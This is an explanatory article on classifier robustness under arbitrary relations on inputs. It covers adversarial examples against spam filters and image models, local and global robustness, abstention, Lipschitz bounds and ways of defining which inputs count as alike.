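# Robustness of classifiers under an arbitrary relation on inputs, and robust accuracy

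## Background: classifiers, accuracy and inputs that should be treated alike

A classifier is a function that assigns one label to every input. A spam filter labels an email "legitimate" or "spam", and an image classifier labels a grid of pixel values with the name of an object. A classifier is robust when it gives the same prediction for inputs that should be treated alike, such as two copies of an advertisement that differ by one misspelt word. Much of the research on robustness has counted inputs as alike when their pixel values differ by a very small amount. But the same requirement makes sense for any pairing of inputs, including emails and computer programs, where pixel distance does not apply.

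### Accuracy and adversarial examples

Write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true label. The data distribution D is the probability distribution from which labelled inputs (x, y) come: for a spam filter, the mix of mail that arrives, with the correct label attached to each message. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that h is right on such a message:

accuracy of h = P[h(x) = y], where (x, y) comes from D.

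A classifier's ordinary risk is one minus its accuracy. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) write this risk as the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x), where h is the classifier and c(x) is the true label of the input x.

Nobody has access to D, so testers estimate accuracy on a sample not used in training. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) did this for six neural-network filters in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. They used a public collection of about 33,700 emails, about half of them spam, and held back a fifth for the test. All six filters scored between 97 and just over 99 per cent. One, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), classified 6,647 of 6,744 test messages correctly, or 98.56 per cent.

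They then altered the test messages. They fed each word to the LSTM by itself, recorded how strongly the word indicated spam, and used these weights to choose which 3 per cent of the corpus to alter. When they replaced the chosen words with a marker for "unknown word", the same filter's accuracy fell to 55.38 per cent and its errors rose from 97 to 3,009.

Such altered messages are adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term for any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Many other authors reserve it for a small change, or perturbation, to an input that the model had handled correctly.

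The narrower usage comes from work on images, but the subject is older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first seminal work to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters with a few wording changes that left the message readable. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, lists a forerunner from 1988. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for correctly classified images that had been changed too slightly for the eye to notice, but enough to make a network name the wrong object. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a similar effect in newer models, where small image perturbations change the text a model writes about a picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved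 that, under mild conditions, convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with random weights are vulnerable too. For a typical input x made of d numbers, a change of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough, up to a constant factor. With d = 10,000, that is on the order of 1 per cent of the input's length.

### Sampled inputs and chosen inputs

High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier h is correct on inputs chosen by an adversary, meaning anyone who picks inputs to make h err. Accuracy is an average weighted by D, so an error on an input that D almost never produces barely lowers it, but an adversary needs only one such input. For example, flipping a perfect classifier's predictions on a set of inputs that has probability zero under D leaves its accuracy at exactly 100 per cent, but an adversary who can reach that set can make it err every time.

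This can happen with trained networks as well as in contrived cases. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, set up a task in which the true label of every point is known. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million new random points. They then found errors by moving step by step along a sphere, which kept the true label fixed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

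Spheres are artificial, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, doubts that their geometry by itself explains adversarial images. But the gap between sampling and searching also appears in real data. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Changes designed to cause errors, about a sixteenth as large by standard deviation, reduced accuracy to zero.

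Low accuracy, however, is informative about chosen inputs. If h errs on 1 per cent of ordinary messages, an adversary who can choose among them can submit one after another until h makes an error, without altering any. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer and colleagues, describes a closely related "test set attack", in which the adversary changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the given input wrong. Several defences against small perturbations raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

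### Why the adversary needs limits

Suppose an adversary may replace any input with any other, and the correct answer remains the label of the original. If h uses both labels, the adversary can replace each legitimate message with one that h classifies as spam, and each spam message with one that h classifies as legitimate, so h is always wrong. If h gives every input the same label, no replacement can change its answer, but it misclassifies every message in the other class. When the two classes are equally common, the best attainable accuracy against this adversary is therefore 50 per cent, achieved by a filter that ignores its input.

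The argument depends on judging the classifier's answer on the replacement input against the original input's label. If the answer were judged against the replacement's own true label, a classifier that was correct on every possible input would remain correct after any replacement. Diochnos and colleagues treat these two approaches as separate definitions, which agree when no permitted change alters the true label.

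Any question about robustness must specify what the adversary can do. In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer and colleagues ask for an attacker with "meaningful restrictions" who can still do damage within them, and they look to real cases for those restrictions. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement. Neither attacker cares whether a person could distinguish the result from an original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker had to make an undetectable change and could not find a compelling one, which is a serious objection to treating undetectability as the standard limit.

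### Relations and allowed sets

A relation gives a way to write down any such limit. A relation R on inputs is a set of ordered pairs (x, z), and a pair in R says that the adversary may present z in place of x. For each x, the allowed set N(x) collects every input that may take its place:

N(x) = {z : (x, z) is in R}.

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) uses this definition to study how much data a learner needs when someone will tamper with the test inputs. It calls N(x) a neighbourhood and requires it to contain at least one input, so that the adversary always has something to present. If R pairs each input only with itself, then N(x) = {x} and the problem is ordinary classification. If R contains every pair, we get the hopeless case above. If R₁ is contained in R₂, no classifier has a lower risk against R₂ than against R₁, because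 the adversary keeps all its earlier options. The familiar small-perturbation case puts (x, z) in R when the distance between x and z is at most some number ε.

Three properties of relations matter for what follows, and family life supplies examples of all of them.

- A relation is *reflexive* when it pairs everything with itself. "Is at least as old as" is reflexive, since everyone is at least as old as herself. A reflexive R lets the adversary leave the input alone.
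- It is *symmetric* when (z, x) is in R whenever (x, z) is. "Is a sibling of" is symmetric. If a spammer may only delete words, R is not symmetric, because he can shorten a long message and cannot get the long one back.
- It is *transitive* when (x, z) and (z, w) in R always bring (x, w) with them. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive. Under a transitive R, a second change gets the adversary nothing that a single change could not.

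The relation "differs by a small change from" is usually not transitive. For example, "lives within a kilometre of" is reflexive and symmetric, but two people who live a kilometre from a third person, in opposite directions, live two kilometres from each other.

### Six messages in a row

A small example makes the definitions easier to check. Six messages are numbered 1 to 6, and each arrives with probability 1/6. Messages 1 to 3 are legitimate and 4 to 6 are spam. One edit can change a message into the one numbered just before or after it. The relation R pairs each message with itself and with any message one edit away, so the adversary may make at most one edit. The threshold classifier h labels messages 1 to 3 legitimate and 4 to 6 spam.

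| Message x | True label | Prediction h(x) | Allowed set N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | legitimate | legitimate | {1, 2} |
| 2 | legitimate | legitimate | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | legitimate | legitimate | {2, 3, 4} |
| 4 | spam | spam | {3, 4, 5} |
| 5 | spam | spam | {4, 5, 6} |
| 6 | spam | spam | {5, 6} |

The classifier is right on all six messages, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. R contains 16 ordered pairs, of which six join a message to itself and ten join neighbours, five in each direction. R is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since (1, 2) and (2, 3) are in R but (1, 3) is not. If the adversary could edit without limit, it could turn any message into any other, so R would contain all 36 pairs and no classifier could have robust accuracy above 50 per cent.

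Only N(3) and N(4) contain messages from both sides of the threshold. Unlike ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes this into account, because it counts a message as a success only if h predicts that message's label for every message in its allowed set.

### Allowed sets and feasible sets

Whoever defines the test chooses R, and with it the allowed sets. The feasible set of x contains the inputs an adversary can actually produce from x, given their tools, their money and what they want the message to do. It does not depend on the choice of R, so the allowed set of x may include inputs the adversary can't produce or leave out inputs they can.

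An allowed set may be too broad. A change to a piece of malware helps its author only if the program still runs and still does harm, so Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by the space of modifications available in the given application. NIST reports, from studies of network traffic and phishing, that attack methods that change numbers freely, as one can with pixels, produce infeasible examples when applied to such constrained data.

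It may also be too narrow. The designer of a spam filter in 2004 might have allowed for misspelt words and for harmless words added as padding. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. NIST describes a more recent case in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods of the research literature.

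The choice can greatly affect a score. When Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced the chosen words with synonyms, the LSTM filter kept an accuracy of 96.34 per cent, partly because many of the words had no available synonym. Inserting extra characters into the words lowered accuracy to 64.43 per cent, and replacing the words with the unknown-word marker, as above, lowered it to 55.38 per cent. It is not clear which figure a spammer could achieve. A spammer cannot type the marker itself, though a misspelling the filter has never seen may have the same effect. The tests also altered legitimate mail, which a spammer does not write. Spam that loses its selling words may also fail as advertising.

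In the row of six, suppose the tester allows one edit but the adversary can make two. From message 5, the allowed set is {4, 5, 6}, and h classifies all three messages as spam. The feasible set is {3, 4, 5, 6}, which also includes message 3, which h does not classify as spam. Now suppose the adversary can make only one edit and, being a spammer, starts only from messages 4 to 6. The pair (3, 4) is still in R, but nobody will turn message 3 into message 4, so a test that counts that change as a failure makes the filter look worse than it is.

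## Robustness as the same prediction on related inputs

Given a relation R, a tester can check whether a classifier h keeps the same prediction when an adversary replaces an input with a related one. Many useful classifiers pass this check on most inputs. Under many common relations, however, a classifier that must always answer can pass on every input only if it makes the same prediction for all inputs.

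### Local and global robustness

A classifier h is *locally robust* at an input x when

for every z in N(x), h(z) = h(x).

Here x stays fixed and only z varies. The classifier is *globally robust* when

for every x, and for every z in N(x), h(z) = h(x).

In the row of six messages, the threshold classifier is locally robust at messages 1, 2, 5 and 6. It is not locally robust at messages 3 and 4, because their allowed sets include messages on the other side of the threshold. Either failure alone rules out global robustness.

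Neither formula includes the true label. So, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), if a model is confidently wrong at x, a proof of local robustness guarantees only that it stays wrong on every nearby input.

Global robustness is also harder to check by computer, because a proof has to compare two runs of the network with neither input fixed in advance. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for global robustness handled tens at most. Their own tool handles networks with up to 500 neurons.

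The term "global robustness" has no agreed definition, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes. Some papers, including *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), use a version with two parameters, ε and δ. As Izza and Marques-Silva state it in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), inputs within ε of each other must produce outputs within δ of each other. They argue that this definition suits networks that output a quantity but not classifiers, because two nearly equal outputs can still lead to different classes.

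### The corrupted classifier

Nothing in the two formulas depends on distance. For problems with two classes and an arbitrary relation R, Cullina and colleagues found a way to build the adversary into the classifier. Their *corrupted* classifier, written κ_R(h), takes its output at x from the predictions of h on the whole of N(x):

- "legitimate" if h labels every member of N(x) legitimate;
- "spam" if h labels every member of N(x) spam;
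- "always wrong" if h uses both labels on N(x).

"Always wrong" counts as an error whatever the true label of x, because the adversary can pick an input that gets the other label.

| Message x | True label | Predictions of h on N(x) | Corrupted classifier at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | legitimate | legitimate, legitimate | legitimate |
| 2 | legitimate | legitimate, legitimate, legitimate | legitimate |
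| 3 | legitimate | legitimate, legitimate, spam | always wrong |
| 4 | spam | legitimate, spam, spam | always wrong |
| 5 | spam | spam, spam, spam | spam |
| 6 | spam | spam, spam | spam |

The corrupted classifier errs on two of the six messages, so its ordinary risk is 1/3. Cullina and colleagues prove that the corrupted classifier's ordinary risk always equals the risk of h against the adversary. The two are equal because the adversary can make h err at x exactly when h gives some member of N(x) a label other than the true label of x, and this is exactly when the corrupted classifier's output at x differs from that true label. This turns an adversarial problem into an ordinary one with a third output, which let them adapt standard proofs about how much training data a learner needs.

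The corrupted classifier's output at x depends on the predictions across N(x), which may not include x itself if R is not reflexive. Suppose a mail gateway adds a footer to every message, and the footer always turns message 3 into message 4. Then N(3) = {4}, and the corrupted classifier outputs "spam" at message 3, although h labels that message legitimate. If R is reflexive, this cannot happen, and h is globally robust exactly when the corrupted classifier equals h.

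### Why global robustness can force a constant answer

The relation R defines a graph whose points are the inputs, with two points joined whenever R pairs them in either order. A *connected component* consists of all the points that can be reached from some starting point along these joins. A globally robust classifier must make the same prediction for all inputs in the same component.

To prove it, take two inputs x and w in the same component. Some chain x = x₀, x₁, …, x_k = w connects them, with each neighbouring pair joined. Global robustness gives h(x₀) = h(x₁), h(x₁) = h(x₂), and so on, so h(x) = h(w). Conversely, if h is constant on each component, it is globally robust, because joined inputs lie in the same component.

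The argument works because equality of predictions is symmetric and transitive even when R is neither. A classifier that never changes its prediction after one edit therefore never changes it after fifty, so limiting the number of edits makes no difference to global robustness.

The six messages form a single component, so only two of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to label them are globally robust, labeling them all "legitimate" or all "spam". Each has an accuracy of 3/6. If messages 3 and 4 were not joined, the components would be {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the threshold classifier would be globally robust with perfect accuracy.

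Some relations have many components. For example, if R pairs messages that differ only in capitalisation, each component contains the different capitalisations of one text. A filter that first converts every message to lower case is then globally robust, however it then classifies the text.

Suppose R pairs all inputs at distance ε or less, for some fixed ε above zero, and the input space contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then a globally robust classifier must give every input the same label, however small ε is, because a chain of steps no longer than ε joins any two inputs. For example, an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 784 pixel values. With these scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √784 = 28 apart, so at ε = 0.3 a chain of 94 steps is enough to join any two images, and a globally robust classifier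 would have to give every digit the same label.

The same is true of any connected space, with or without straight lines. Everything within ε of a reachable point is reachable, and everything within ε of an unreachable point is unreachable, so both sets are open. Since a connected space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets, every point is reachable. The result can fail in a space that is not connected. If the only inputs are points on the two concentric spheres used by Gilmer and colleagues, which lie 0.3 apart, no chain crosses the gap for any ε below 0.3, and a perfect classifier is globally robust.

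Izza and Marques-Silva prove the result for real-valued inputs and extend it to discrete ones, where a chain of single-feature changes joins every pair of inputs if an adversary may change any one feature to any value. They argue that efforts to certify robustness are futile because every non-constant classifier has points at which it is not locally robust. Their example is a classifier of single numbers with a threshold near 0.6946. It is locally robust at all five of its training points for any ε below 0.0054, but at the threshold itself it is not robust for any ε. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that a model is robust when the claim is based on a sample of inputs. It does not undermine a proof about one input, because the threshold classifier's failure at message 3 does not affect whether an edit to message 1 can change its answer.

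### Abstention

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the requirement global but let the classifier abstain, meaning that it declines to name a class. For a general relation, their condition becomes:

for every pair (x, z) in R, either h(x) = h(z), or h abstains on x, or h abstains on z.

They use ⊥ for an abstention, which may be an acceptable response to a doctored message. Cullina and colleagues use the same symbol for an output that is always wrong.

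Suppose the filter abstains on message 4 and otherwise keeps its labels, with messages 1 to 3 legitimate and 5 and 6 spam. The only related pairs with different outputs are 3–4 and 4–5, and both include the abstention. Messages 3 and 5 receive different classes, but R does not relate them because they are two edits apart. The condition therefore holds, and the filter is right on five of the six messages instead of three.

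The component argument explains why this works. Once the inputs on which the classifier abstains are removed, its prediction must be constant on each component of what remains. The abstentions must therefore cut every path between an input labelled legitimate and one labelled spam. When the messages form a row, abstaining on one message is enough. In a space with many paths between the classes, the cut may have to be large, and how much usefulness the classifier loses depends on how much ordinary mail falls inside the cut. Abstaining on everything also satisfies the condition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so satisfying it is worth little without a separate measure of accuracy.

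A spammer with message 5 can still send message 4 instead and make the classifier abstain. The spammer gains little if the system holds such messages for a person to inspect, but the attack succeeds if the system delivers them.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that the definition cannot be used to verify the security of existing classifiers, because they were not trained to abstain. One answer is to use a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses a related measure, the margin by which the chosen class outscores the next, and requires stable predictions only where this margin is large enough. Athavale and colleagues distinguish two such rules. Under the asymmetric rule, any input near a confidently classified one must receive the same class. Under the symmetric rule, two nearby inputs must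 receive the same class only if the model is confident about both. Suppose a model labels a picture a dog with 95 per cent confidence, and changing a few pixels changes its prediction to cat with 60 per cent confidence. With a threshold of 80 per cent, this violates the asymmetric rule but not the symmetric one. The symmetric rule amounts to treating every low-confidence answer as an abstention, so it protects users only if they disregard those answers.

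Some classes may not need to be separated. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the designer list groups of classes whose decision regions may touch without the classifier abstaining between them. One such group is highways and pastures, which can both appear in the same satellite photograph.

### Half the radius and a cap on the rate of change

Leino and colleagues also show how to turn a classifier F that always answers into one that is globally robust at radius ε. The new classifier returns F's answer at inputs where F is locally robust at radius ε/2 and abstains at all others.

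The proof uses a midpoint. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and both receive an answer. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so local robustness at x₁ and x₂ means that F gives the midpoint the same class as both. The two answers therefore agree.

Checking local robustness at half the adversary's radius fails in the row of six messages when the adversary can make one edit, because no message lies halfway between two messages that are one edit apart. A radius of half an edit includes only the message itself, so the threshold classifier is locally robust at that radius everywhere. The filter would never abstain, and messages 3 and 4 would still receive different classes. The method works when the adversary can make an even number of edits. With two edits, for example, the filter checks local robustness at one edit, abstains on messages 3 and 4, and answers on the rest. The closest messages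 with different answers are then 2 and 5, which are three edits apart. In general, the check may use a smaller symmetric relation whenever any two inputs that R pairs have a common neighbour under the smaller relation.

The factor of two also limits how much abstention can help. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, starts with an abstaining classifier that labels x correctly and, for every change to x of size up to ε, either answers correctly or abstains. He uses it to build a classifier that always answers and is robust to changes of size up to ε/2. When the original abstains on an input z, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the original does label, and copies that label. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search always finds such an input, because the original labels x. Any input it finds is within ε of x, where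 the original never gives a wrong label. A similar argument shows that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is usually too slow to run on a neural network, so Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether published results are plausible. Of 14 published defences that detect adversarial inputs, the reported results for 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known, and later attacks completely broke many of the 14. He also states the converse for any distance, but that proof requires a midpoint, and the row of six messages is a counterexample. The threshold classifier makes no errors when the adversary is limited to half an edit. No abstaining classifier can match this when the adversary is allowed one edit, because it would have to label message 3 legitimate and message 4 spam, and the adversary could then turn one into the other.

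To check local robustness quickly, Leino and colleagues use a *Lipschitz bound*, a cap on how fast an output can change as the input moves. A network computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score. The number K_i is a Lipschitz bound for that score if moving the input a distance r never changes the score by more than K_i × r. When j is the predicted class, the network answers only if

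f_j(x) > f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) × r for every other class i.

In the worst case, the leading score falls by K_j × r while another rises by K_i × r, and the inequality ensures that the leading score remains higher. Suppose K_j and K_i are both 2 and r is 0.5. If spam scores 5 and legitimate scores 2, moving the input by a distance of 0.5 can bring the scores no closer than 4 and 3, so the filter answers "spam". If legitimate scores 3.5 instead, the same move could make it the higher score, so the filter abstains. Setting r = ε/2 makes the whole network globally robust at ε.

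The check needs only scores the network has already computed, but it is useless if the bounds are large. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the whole network, which Brau and colleagues describe as typically far too pessimistic. Leino and colleagues therefore include abstention during training as an extra class that is never correct, so that the network learns to keep its bounds low. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their bound was about 16, several orders of magnitude below that of a conventionally trained network. On handwritten digits, their network was correct and provably locally robust on 95.7 per cent of test images at r = 0.3, but on only 62.8 per cent at r = 1.58.

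These proofs hold only if each K is an upper bound. According to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), the fast estimate used in training does not guarantee this, so its program recomputes the bounds after training.

### Whether robustness should be independent of accuracy

A spam filter that labels every message legitimate is perfectly robust under this definition, but it lets in all spam. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) accept this result in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* rather than treating it as a flaw in the definition. One of their two principles is that robustness and accuracy are separate properties, and that a constant classifier always has the maximum robustness. The other is that robustness must not depend on the algorithm used to measure it. The success rate of a particular attack is then an estimate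 of robustness, and a better attack may give a different estimate.

Their framework replaces the allowed set with a probability distribution Q over the inputs that may replace x. The basic measure at x is the probability that h makes the same prediction on a replacement drawn from Q as it does on x. If Q is uniform on N(x) in the row of six, the threshold classifier scores 1 at messages 1, 2, 5 and 6 and 2/3 at messages 3 and 4, for an average of 8/9. A designer worried about adversaries, who choose their edits rather than make them at random, can count only the inputs that score exactly 1, which gives 4/6.

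Tibo and colleagues then connect robustness to accuracy. Suppose h has accuracy α on ordinary inputs, and a replacement changes the true label with probability at most η and the prediction with probability δ. Then h has accuracy at least α − η − δ on the replaced inputs. A constant filter has δ = 0 but α of only 1/2, so it is perfectly robust but inaccurate. This seems the right way to see the constant classifier, since stability can only preserve the accuracy a classifier already has. Measuring stability separately is also practical, because one can check it on unlabelled mail.

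Other definitions also depend on the correct label. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses a relation between datasets that pairs a test set with every slightly altered version of it. A classifier is robust for a class if it still recognises enough members of that class in every altered version. A filter that labels everything spam recognises all spam but no legitimate mail, so requiring robustness for both classes excludes it.

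Another proposal lets the required stability vary between inputs. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out that a single large radius makes it impossible to be both accurate and robust at points close to the other class, although points far from it could have a wide margin. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires the prediction to stay constant around x only as far as the most accurate possible predictor's does. Robustness then never conflicts with accuracy, but a tester cannot simply estimate it from a sample, because it depends on an unknown predictor. In the row of six messages, that predictor changes its answer between messages 3 and 4, so the threshold classifier passes. This result is reasonable if message 3 is harmless whoever sends it, but wrong if a spammer who turns message 4 into message 3 has still delivered the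 advertisement.

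## Ways of specifying the relation

To apply these definitions, a tester needs a rule for which pairs belong to R. In the row of six messages, the rule was "at most one edit". Images, emails and programs need other rules. These differ in how easily a tester can check a pair and in whether the relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

| Rule for pairing x with z | Reflexive | Symmetric | Transitive |
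|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance of at most ε | yes | yes | no |
| Any transformation from a full group | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation by at most 30°, ignoring pixel rounding | yes | yes | no |
| Word swaps from a fixed list | yes | only if the list is | rarely |
| Closeness in another model's embedding | yes | yes | no |
| Changes to a program that keep its behaviour | usually | not if the attacker can only add code | yes, if changes are unlimited |
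| A set learned from examples | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| A change to one named feature | yes | in principle | no |

### Distance between pixel values

The most common rule relates two inputs, each a list of numbers, if the distance between them is within a limit ε. The L∞ distance is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance. Both are quick to compute, so it is easy to check whether two inputs are related. Like "lives within a kilometre of", the relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If the limit varies between inputs, symmetry can fail as well. For example, if x has a limit of 2, y has a limit of 1, and they are 1.5 apart, then x is related to y but y is not related to x.

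Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images can look alike without being close in such a distance, although images that are close enough do look alike. If a 28 by 28 pixel image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1. The L2 distance is then 28, the maximum for images of this size, but a person would hardly notice the change. Ordinary photographs behave similarly. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every test image in CIFAR-10, and none of the results fell within the usual distance limits of its original.

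### Rotations, shifts and other transformations

A tester can instead list some transformations and pair x with every image they produce. Engstrom and colleagues rotated each image about its centre and then shifted it horizontally and vertically, so three numbers describe any change. The pair (x, z) is in R if some permitted choice of these numbers produces z from x. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width, which is 3 pixels in CIFAR-10. Trying 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts gives 775 combinations per image. This search lowered a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93 to 3 per cent, so images that a distance limit leaves out can greatly reduce accuracy.

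A *group* of transformations, such as rotations through all angles, includes "do nothing", the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. *Discriminate-and-Rectify Encoders* (2017) pairs x with z whenever some member of a group turns x into z. Doing nothing makes this relation reflexive, the reverses make it symmetric, and the combinations make it transitive, so it is an *equivalence relation*. It divides the inputs into separate classes and pairs every input with every other input in its class. For rotations, each class is an *orbit*, which contains all the rotated copies of one image, as *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) explains.

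The connected components of an equivalence relation are its equivalence classes, which are the orbits when the relation comes from a group of transformations. A classifier can therefore be globally robust to the group if it first converts each image to one standard member of its orbit, as the earlier filter converted every message to lower case.

Rotations of at most 30° do not form a group. They include the zero turn and the reverse of every turn, but two turns of 30° make one of 60°, which is outside the range. The limit affects local robustness but not global robustness, because six turns of 30° make a half turn, which changes a 6 into a 9. Turns also add up in one of Engstrom and colleagues' defences, which takes a majority vote over copies of the input turned by up to 15°. If an adversary has already turned the image by 30°, some copies are 45° from the original.

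Combining rotations with shifts can also make the relation asymmetric. Suppose an adversary rotates an image by 30° and then shifts it by the maximum of 3 pixels along each axis. Undoing this in the same order requires rotating the image back by 30° and then shifting it about 4.1 pixels along one axis and 1.1 along the other. The 4.1-pixel shift exceeds the limit.

On a pixel grid, even pure rotations do not generally combine or reverse exactly. Most rotated pixels land between grid positions, so software fills the grid by averaging neighbouring values, which is known as interpolation. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that two interpolated rotations in a row do not give the same picture as a single rotation through the combined angle. Turning the image back does not generally restore its pixel values either, so the relation is not symmetric.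 Interpolation is also why *TSS* (2020) needs an extra step to certify robustness to rotation and scaling. Quarter turns of a square image are an exception, because they only move pixels from one grid position to another, and the four turns form a group.

A relation defined by a list of transformations excludes any change not on the list. For example, a relation made up of rotations and translations excludes a slight change in brightness that a distance limit would allow.

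### Word substitutions

For text, a tester can list permitted replacements for each word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, pair a sentence x with z when z has the same number of words and each is either the original word or one of its permitted replacements. Checking one pair is quick, but the allowed set soon becomes too large to check in full, because the choices multiply. If every word has two replacements, there are three options for each position and 3^L versions of a sentence with L words. *SAFER* (2020) lets the tester cap the number of changed words, which slows the growth considerably:

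| Words in sentence | Versions, any number of words changed | Versions, at most two words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 51 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 201 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 801 |

Jia and colleagues worked with film reviews that often run to hundreds of words. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹.

The relation is reflexive, since every word may stay as it is. *SAFER* assumes that it is also symmetric, but symmetry depends on how one chooses the replacements. Jia and colleagues took each word's replacements from its eight nearest neighbours in a space that represents words as points and keeps opposites apart. Nearest neighbours need not be mutual. If three words lie on a line at 0, 2 and 3, the first word's nearest neighbour is the second, but the second's is the third. In their tests, Jia and colleagues also excluded any replacement that made the text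 much less probable according to a language model. This rule can allow a change from an awkward word to a natural one but forbid the reverse.

The relation between a word and its allowed replacements is not transitive, and a chain of replacements can link words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by such a chain as one word, which would have guaranteed robustness. But of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier of film reviews that ignored the differences between these words would be of little use. Because of these chains, it also matters whether an attacker looks up replacements for the original text or for the latest version. An earlier attack used the latest version, so one word could change several times and move far from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues looked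 up all replacements for the original sentence and allowed each word to change only once.

Word lists don't cover insertions, deletions or changes of word order. For example, they exclude messages in which a spammer has split a word in two with a space.

### Closeness in another model's embedding

Distance limits and word lists compare the surface of two inputs. To compare their content, a tester can use a second trained model S, which converts each input into a list of numbers known as its *embedding*. The relation then pairs x with z when

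distance between S(x) and S(z) ≤ ε.

In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) use this rule for what they call semantic robustness. Their general definition also covers pixel distance and the fairness requirement that a system treat similar people alike.

The relation is reflexive and symmetric because it uses a distance, but any errors in S become part of the definition. Suppose S places messages 1 to 5 at the points 1 to 5 on a line, but mistakenly places message 6 at 1.5. With ε = 1, the allowed set of message 6 is {1, 2, 6}, and message 6 becomes a permitted replacement for messages 1 and 2. The threshold classifier was locally robust at four messages under the one-edit relation, but under this relation it is locally robust only at message 5.

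An error in S can also improve a score. Gupta and colleagues looked for pairs of similar images that received different labels in image collections with corruptions such as blur. They usually found fewer such pairs as the corruption became more severe. They suspect that heavy corruption moved the altered image so far from its original in the embedding that the two no longer counted as similar. If so, S excluded the hardest cases from the test.

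For images, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted the allowed set to contain every image that a person could not tell from the original. No formula for human perception exists, so they used LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activity on each image. In their study of seven kinds of alteration, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements of which changes were visible. This supports LPIPS as a measure of visibility on average, but an adversary looks for images on which it fails. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) points out that LPIPS might be vulnerable to imperceptible changes. Even with a perfect measure of visibility, the allowed set would leave out visible changes that do not alter what the picture shows, such as a sticker on a road sign.

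The errors can be large with text. Many systems compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safety check that accepted a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60. The check accepted every rewrite, including 15 that were faithful and 56 that changed the meaning. One of the 56 replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

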